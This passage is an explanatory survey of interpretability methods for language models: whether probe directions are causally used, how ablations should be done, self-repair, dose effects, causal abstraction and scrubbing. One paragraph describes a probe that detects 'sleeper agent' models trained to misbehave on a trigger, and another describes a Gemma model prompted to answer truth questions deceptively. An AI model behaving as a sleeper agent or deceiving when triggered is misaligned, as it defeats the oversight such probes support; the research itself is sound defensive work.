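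Testing a probe on new data is the standard safeguard, but it worked in only one of the networks. In Llama, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's barely changed. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new sequences. Chance can't explain the unpenalised probe's weights in the small transformer, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The quiet directions must have had a real but unused relationship with the hidden states, and Emneby and colleagues do not explain where it comes from.

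The ridge probe had some advantage, because the researchers chose its penalty by the same measure shown in the table. But they could choose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted only to decode, so it is still informative that one of them came so close to DAS. The penalty also didn't simply favour the directions that vary most. In Llama, the direction with the greatest variance had about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen probe's direction, and the two overlapped little.

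Even the best directions give limited control over Llama. With errors of 7.1 and 6.4, the output typically misses by about two and a half decades, compared with 3.7 decades without intervention. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth year the model hasn't learned.

The derivation covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes in practice are classifiers. Some evidence suggests that classifiers are just as sensitive to the penalty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes for truth with different penalties, and every probe was at least 98% accurate on the training data. They then listed the 30 features with the most weight in each probe. Of all the features on the unpenalised probe's list or the most heavily penalised probe's list, only 7% were on both. They therefore used another truth probe,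 which has no penalty to choose.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

That probe reads whether a factual statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. In the experiment, the prompt told the model to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False". Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activation into 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

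$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Two rankings of the features had only 12 of their top 100 in common. One ranked features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The other ranked them by gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature.

They then removed three kinds of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

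The contrast was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The order was the same, but removing probe-only features clearly had some effect on the model.

Comparing sets of 16 features shows more precisely what went wrong with the probe-only ones.

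| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features with the largest contribution to the probe | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the model. Removing only the 16 features in the first row had almost the same effect. The researchers chose these features by how active they were as well as by their direction. A feature can point the same way as the probe but contribute little because it is rarely active. Similarly, a large attention weight on a short vector adds little. The paper's title is therefore broader than its main result, which is that the probe's weights alone don't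 identify the features that affect the model's answers.

Removing the features changed 90 of the model's answers in a sample of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features push the model towards "True". The difference is partly due to the model having answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left more "True" answers to change. Removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, which still supports their reading, but less strongly than the raw counts. It also did not make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

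### Directions that do steer

Many readable directions do change a model's behaviour. A common way to find one is to subtract the average activation on one group of inputs from the average on another:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{model refuses}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{model complies})$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations can make a model refuse more often, and removing $v$ can make it refuse less often. Barez and colleagues describe this steering as both a way to control models and a causal test of a probe.

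Emneby and colleagues' formula helps to explain why this simple method works. As the penalty grows, a ridge probe's weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the property. If the property has only two values, that covariance points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages, so a probe with a very heavy penalty also points in that direction and does not inflate the quiet directions. But in Llama, the ridge probes moved towards the DAS direction as the penalty grew and then away from it, so a heavier penalty isn't always better.

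A researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate probe may miss the layer where removing the probe's direction most lowers the model's accuracy. Jiang trained three pretrained language models to track how deeply brackets are nested, then removed the probe's direction at each layer. In the Mamba model, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Removing it at layer 19 lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the drop varied widely between training runs.

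Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found both outcomes with the same method. In models that handle both images and text, they computed the difference between the average image and text representations, then removed this direction while the models solved text-only problems.

Removing the direction from Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on problems about following directions and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on the first task by 2 points. The direction was also most readable in the layer where removing it did the most harm.

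Another model, BAGEL, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing the direction hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones in the generation pathway but not in the understanding pathway, even though the direction could be decoded there with 73% accuracy.

To explain such differences, Zhang and colleagues propose three measurements:

1. **Concentration** is the share of an activation's squared length that lies along the direction. It is a poor predictor of use on its own, since the direction in Chameleon-7B accounted for only 0.14% after the researchers subtracted the average activation.
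2. **Alignment** measures how close the readable direction is to the one the model uses. This is the most relevant of the three, but a researcher can only calculate it after finding the second direction by intervention.
3. **Semantic location** describes which comparison, and which layer, reveals the direction the model uses.

In BAGEL's understanding pathway, the direction from which the information could be decoded lay close to the direction of greatest variance, yet removing it had no selective effect. So although very low variance along a probe's direction is a good reason to distrust the probe, high variance does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

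An intervention can also fail because the researcher estimated the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the direction without running real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. They then estimated a new direction from real images, and removing that one harmed the spatial task by 33 points more than the logical one. The first result had shown only that the model did not use the first direction.

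A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it decodes. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. The researchers built it by comparing activations after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, which is enough for it to serve as an alarm.

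## What an ablation measures

The experiments that exposed misleading probes all removed something from a model and measured the change in its output. Deleting words from the input is a similar test, and its results depend heavily on whether the model was trained on text with such gaps. Removing a component inside the model, such as an attention head, is harder because later layers always receive some value from it, even if that value is zero, whereas a word can simply be left out. The researcher has to choose the value, and what the ablation measures depends on that choice.

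### What to put in a component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices and add one of their own, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What would the model do if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | What would the model do if the component gave its average output every time? |
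| Resample | Its value on another input, chosen at random | What would the model do if this component alone had processed a different text? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a near copy of the input, with the relevant detail changed | What would the model do if this component alone had received the other detail? |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | How well could the model do without any information about the input from this component? |

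A small example shows how much the results of different ablations can differ. Suppose a component's activation $a$ is 11 on half of all inputs and 9 on the other half. In one model, the later layers compute $a - 10$, so the output is 1 or −1. In another, they compute $(a - 10)^2$, so the output is 1 for both values. The table shows the average squared change in the output after each ablation.

| Ablation | Output is $a - 10$ | Output is $(a - 10)^2$ |
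|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9,801 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

In the second model, mean ablation has an effect only because it sets the component to its average, 10, which is a value the component never takes. Zero ablation has a very large effect for the same reason.

Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never happened in training. They contrast it with deletion, the loss of information about the current input, which is usually what a researcher wants to measure. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible by choosing the constant

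$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M(X; a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the average.

They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the best constant. Zero and the average are themselves constants, so neither can do less. Resampling draws a new value each time, and the average damage over many draws can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

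Li and Janson compared the damage done by different abl methods in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage that the older methods measured, at least in this task.

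The ranking of the components also changed with the ablation method. Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Mean and optimal ablation, like the prostate-scan test that replaced gates with their averages, cannot detect the effect of a component that adds the same vector on every input, or of a weight that a designer fixed at 0.8. To measure the effect of such a weight, a researcher has to compare it with a different value, such as equal weights for all inputs.

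The most damaging method also varies between experiments. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Mistral 7B normally predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly. This fell to 51.3% when each neuron was set to its most common value, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation and between 17.9% and 27.0% with three kinds of resampling. Resampling did the most damage here, while zero ablation did the most in Li and Janson's experiment, probably because Li and Janson resampled from sentences of the same type, whereas Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens and unrelated generated text.

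Zero ablation remains popular because it is simple. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. This check is easy to do, and a finding that holds under only one kind of replacement probably reflects the replacement more than the component.

### Removing the wrong quantity

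A researcher can also choose a sensible replacement but put it in the wrong place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing code that was supposed to set one attention head to zero.

In GPT-2, each layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after this multiplication. Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are 3 and 1, and the projection is

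$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the first head before the multiplication gives (2, −1). Zeroing the first entry after the multiplication gives (0, 2). This zeroing removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves part of the first head's.

Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In the pattern-copying task, the model was given four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The effects of the wrong ablation had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001. Nothing in the output would have revealed the error, since the wrong version also produced a ranking with a clear top five. Huang's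 code therefore tests that the intervention changes the chosen head's values and nothing else.

### Measures that cannot register the damage

Huang also asked whether accuracy was a suitable measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0%, so every head would look unimportant on the additions.

Accuracy can also hide changes when it is near 100%. In the copying task, the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. That was nearly always enough to make it the model's first choice. Removing a head could lower the probability to 0.29, and the word would still rank first if no other word had a higher probability. Accuracy would then stay the same even though the correct word's probability had fallen by a third. Huang used log-probability for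 the rest of the study because it reflects such changes and can still fall when accuracy is zero.

### Comparing the chosen heads with others

To choose important heads, Huang removed each head in turn on 100 copying examples and took the five whose removal had the largest effects. Huang then measured those five again on 100 new examples. Reusing the original examples would have exaggerated the heads' importance, since some may have ranked in the top five by chance.

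On the new examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm). Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 random sets, drawn from other heads in the same layers, averaged 0.051 nats. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

Matching the layers is a useful control because four of the five heads were in the first two layers. Everything later in the model depends on those layers, so ablating a head there might have a large effect on any task. Other heads from the same layers had much smaller effects, so position alone does not explain the result.

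The five heads might still matter to everything GPT-2 does. Huang tested this by removing them during the additions and subtracting the effect there from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads, and about 8% of random draws gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the study with 500 examples, having committed to the design in advance, and the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads were clearly important for copying, but this evidence doesn't show that they are specific to it. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

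The additions are an imperfect comparison because GPT-2 small can't do them, and a head that disrupts a skill may have a different effect where there is no skill to disrupt. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 may be spoofing. The test is therefore worth repeating with another task and a replacement value other than zero, but the order of its checks is a good model for testing any importance score.

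### When later layers seem to repair the damage

These precautions mainly guard against overstating a component's importance or measuring the wrong kind of importance. An ablation can also understate importance, because the rest of the model changes when a component is removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. The model had to complete 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score from ablating the layer and letting all later layers respond.

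In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though an ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For example, when McGrath and colleagues removed the attention step in layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

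Late MLP layers were the other source of compensation. They normally lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less after an earlier layer that supported the token was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, the random switching-off that earlier researchers suspected teaches models to compensate. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

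Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The logit is the model's score for the correct next token before the softmax, and DE is the head's direct effect on that score. If a head's DE is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mostly in later layers. On average, it made up for only part of the head's lost effect, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

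Part of the effect came from a step that most researchers ignore. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

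Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. A 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution, even though no other component has responded. Across many layers, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. Zero ablation changes the scale most, which is another reason to avoid it.

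They also traced part of the repair to individual neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Usually a few neurons did most of the cancelling, but they differed between prompts.

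In this example, the head adds $x$ to the logit, but removing it would lower the output by only $0.3x$. Either figure could reasonably count as the head's importance. Someone who wants to know whether the answer depends on the head needs $0.3x$, while $x$ may be the right figure for checking whether a weight of 0.8 reflects how strongly a component acts on the model. The small ablation effect can't show that the model does not use the head.

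Rushing and Nanda think most searches for important components will still work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if self-repair reduced their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

A more direct solution is to look for the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the components that seem most important, then measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. If removing head B changes the output by 0.1 while head A is present and by 1.5 once A is gone, B gets a score of 1.4. An ordinary ablation of B would measure only the 0.1 change.

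Some mechanisms seem to have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects, removed them, then used the same method to search for a replacement and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections, but the result shows that researchers can't assume self-repair whenever an ablation has a smaller effect than expected.

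### The dose account

In some cases the arithmetic of the intervention is enough to explain the pattern, even though words such as "repair" and "backup" suggest that the model detects the damage and reacts. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares ablation with patching, also called an interchange intervention. Patching changes the output by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation changes it by the size of one contribution.

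Suppose a model answers "yes" if its score is positive, and the score is the sum of two components that each contribute −1 on one input and +2 on another. The score on the first input is −2. Patching in either component's value from the second input raises the score to +1 and changes the answer. Deleting either component raises the score only to −1, so the answer stays the same. Each component therefore seems decisive under patching but dispensable under deletion. Someone who looked only at the answers might suspect that the remaining component had compensated for the deleted one, even though its output never changed.

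Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more broadly in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair comes from components that already opposed the removed one in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. They had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

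Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. If $m$ is the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, then setting the neuron to any value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the partner.

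Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. If the activations were 4.2 and 3.8 instead, the dose for the true statement would be −20. Mean ablation and resampling also give each pair a different dose. On this account, self-repair looks noisy partly because researchers have unknowingly been giving every prompt a different dose.

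Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other components responded as they varied the dose. At each dose they replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. This gives the component's contribution $E$, which is negative if the component works against the verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

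$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and the gain $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

A counterweight with an own contribution of 0.5 and a gain of −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and +0.5 if an ablation brings the dose to 0. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who compares them sees it switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and concludes that it has started compensating for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda's neuron also follows a single rule, adding $-0.7x$ whatever $x$ is.

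A single deletion can't distinguish the two accounts, because it gives only one point besides the intact model. If a component switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay level as the dose falls and then rise suddenly, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change steadily. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

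Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This count shows how many components responded to the core, while the evidence that they responded linearly comes from the predictions. The size of the gain also correlated at 0.73 with how closely the direction the core adds to the residual stream matches the direction the component responds to. Because that match is calculated from the model's parameters alone, the correlation supports the claim that the opposition exists before anything is removed.

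The account is convincing for these components, but it covers less than its title promises:

- **The task** was a single true-or-false judgement, measured at one token. In a second test, on GPT-2 small's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all of them counterweights.
- **The components** were ones whose parameters favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Components without such a clear connection to the vocabulary may behave differently.
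- **The doses** had to stay between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the straight line does not describe a zero ablation that amounts to a dose of −20.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling, compared with roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in Rushing and Nanda's work. The figures are compatible because swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not shorten the residual stream, whereas setting a whole head to zero usually does. Rescaling may therefore still be a separate cause of self-repair in ordinary ablations.

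*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) concludes that the effect measured by patching one component includes interactions with the state of the others. These interactions can hide or exaggerate the component's importance. They grow with the distance between the original and replacement values, and almost vanish when the model's response is nearly linear between the two. Small changes of known size are therefore easier to interpret than a deletion. For a hand-set weight of 0.8, this would mean trying 0.7 and 0.6 before 0.

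### Removing parts in the worst combination

Removing many components at once can leave the output unchanged even when some of them matter, because their contributions can cancel out. Researchers often overlook this and conclude from an unchanged output that none of the components mattered. Suppose three components contribute +5, −5 and +1 to an output of 1. Removing the first two together changes nothing, but removing only the first lowers the output to −4.

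In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts that add up to the original parameters. For each token, a second network gives every part a "causal importance" score between 0 and 1. Parts that score 0 should be removable, completely or partially, in any combination.

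They test this by multiplying each part by a mask $m$ between its importance score $g$ and 1:

$$g \le m \le 1$$

Plain masking sets every mask to its lowest allowed value, $m = g$. Adversarial masking uses gradient ascent to find the allowed values that do the most damage.

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this prediction and found six. With plain masking, those six raised the probability to 0.895, and with random masks they raised it to 0.969. This would be an excellent explanation by the usual standard, but adversarial masking lowered the probability to less than 0.0005. The six parts could produce "her" by themselves, but the intact model also contains parts that raise the probability of other words and parts that counteract them. When Bushnaq and colleagues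 searched with adversarial masks from the start, they needed 150 parts.

Plain masking can also produce the wrong result for a single component. In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's attention output at that position from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the layer is important. In a reduced model with 158 parts, the same removal leaves the probability almost unchanged, close to 1, under plain masking, but lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masking, close to the full model's 0.015.

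The decomposition does not fully pass its own test, because masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can drastically change the model's predictions. The researchers measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the masked and original models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps.

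How much of this should count against the importance scores is less clear. An adversary who searches long enough can combine thousands of tiny effects from parts that play almost no role in ordinary use, and may push the model into a state no text would produce. If every part that contributes to such a failure counts as important, nearly every part does, and the scores are useless. Bushnaq and colleagues have no complete answer, but suggest requiring robustness to the combinations people are likely to try in practice. For example, an engineer who deletes an agent's lowest-scoring memories a few at a time should test partial deletions as well as removal of the whole group, because two memories that contradict each other may do no harm until one of them is deleted.

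## Whether a causal effect shows that the label is right

Even if the weight of 0.8 on a customer's last message passes every ablation test, the label "recency" may predict the results as well as "importance" does. Testing a label requires predictions that follow from it but not from the alternatives.

### Writing the label as an algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A label alone is too vague to test, so they first write a small algorithm in which the label names one of the variables. They call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if changing an activation always affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

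Their example is a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

1. The researcher writes down the claimed algorithm. It first computes $s = x + y$, then outputs $s + z$.
2. The researcher picks a place in the network, $L$, that may hold $s$. In a real experiment, this means trying many places.
3. The researcher changes the variable in the algorithm. On the input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm outputs 6. If $s$ takes its value from the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
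4. The researcher makes the same change in the network, by copying the activation at $L$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the label is right, the network now outputs 12.
5. The researcher repeats this for other pairs of inputs and compares the outputs.

One successful test is weak evidence that the label is right. All three digits rise by 3 between these two inputs, so an output of 12 fits any label that names the sum of two digits. A source input whose digits don't all rise by the same amount, such as (4, 7, 9), distinguishes between these labels.

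| What $L$ holds | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues' definition requires a match for every pair of inputs, which rules out such coincidences. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general account of the theory, uses this accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

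What counts as a good score depends on the task. If $L$ holds $x + y$, the wrong label $y + z$ predicts the output for only 6.7% of random pairs of inputs. If the network's output were only whether the total is odd or even, the same label would predict it half the time.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a language task with just three possible answers. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The claimed algorithm works out how matching phrases relate, such as "sad baker" and "baker", then combines the results. BERT got 88% of the test examples right, and a BiLSTM got 46%.

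Neither network matched the algorithm on every input, so for each variable Geiger and colleagues searched 1,000 examples for the largest group in which every swap between two members gave the predicted answer. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost all variables, and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. Choosing a group after seeing the results makes a network seem to match the algorithm better, so the comparison between networks is more informative than the size of either network's groups. Probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every place the researchers tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

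### Swapping values that should mean the same

A label also implies that replacing one value with another that has the same meaning should not change the output. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research built a method called causal scrubbing on this idea in 2022.

The researcher first states which inputs should give an activation the same meaning, then replaces the activation with its value on a random input from that group. Activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant get values from any input at all. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before:

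$$\text{share of performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the network's average error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error when every activation comes from a random input.

In the adding network, the label $x + y$ allows a swap from (3, 0, 8) into (1, 2, 3), because the first two digits add up to 3 in both. If the label is right, the output should stay at 6. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would become 8, and if it held $y + z$, 9.

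This test misses two kinds of error. First, a component that the network ignores passes under any label, because replacing it never changes the output. Swaps between values with different meanings catch this error, because the output should then change but doesn't. Second, a label can be too detailed. If $L$ holds only the sum but the researcher claims that it holds $x$ and $y$ separately, every permitted swap preserves both digits and therefore the sum, so the label passes. The researcher can find this mistake only by trying to change $x$ without changing $y$.

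Requiring interchangeable values for every part of an explanation is easiest when the explanation is small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and a person can trace them.

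One of their circuits determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

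If these names are right, replacing the classifier's value at one double mark with its value at any other double mark should not change the ending, whatever the text between the marks. Substituting a value from a single mark should change it. An interchangeability test checks the first prediction for any two values that share a label.

Ablation alone can't check whether the names are right. When Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuits with average values, the models still did their tasks, and removing the circuits severely damaged their performance. These results support the choice of parts, but swapping the names of two neurons wouldn't change them. Gao and colleagues therefore checked their descriptions with separate patching experiments. They also found that only some of the parts keep one meaning across all the training text, so a name may be right when the model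 is closing a quotation and wrong elsewhere.

Another circuit has a reasonable name that is slightly wrong. To finish a Python list, the model has to output one closing bracket, or two if the list sits inside another. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the earlier tokens, and Gao and colleagues call the result the "nesting depth". But the average also depends on the length of the text. Among 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 gives the right answer. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should output one closing bracket instead of two.

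Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. "Share of open brackets so far" is therefore a better label than "nesting depth", although the two predict the same answers on short lists.

### A swap that wakes an unused pathway

A swap can also give the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher swaps only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. They build a misleading direction out of two others:

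$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later layers. Changing the value along the dormant direction would affect them, but that value is the same on both inputs, so it normally doesn't make the model's outputs differ.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $(c, d)$, and the output is simply $d$. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. A researcher now copies A's component along $v$ into B:

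$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output rises to 1. The two inputs differ along $v$ only because of the first entry, and the output changes only because of the second. If A and B differ in, say, which name comes first in a sentence, the researcher will probably conclude that $v$ encodes the order of the names. Distributed alignment search looks for directions with this kind of effect, so it can find such a $v$.

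Two checks reveal the problem in this example. The first replaces B's whole activation with A's, which gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. The second removes the disconnected part from $v$. A and B have the same value along the remaining direction, so the swap no longer changes anything.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model chooses between "Mary" and "John". Distributed alignment search identified a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The same method found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed its role. They conclude that swapping along a direction can work, but that an effect on the output is not enough evidence by itself, particularly inside MLP layers.

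In the misleading example, $v$ and the direction perpendicular to it both differ between A and B and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. Someone could also say that the layer contains two real representations and that the swap disturbs only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible because it would mean that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a cancelling pair.

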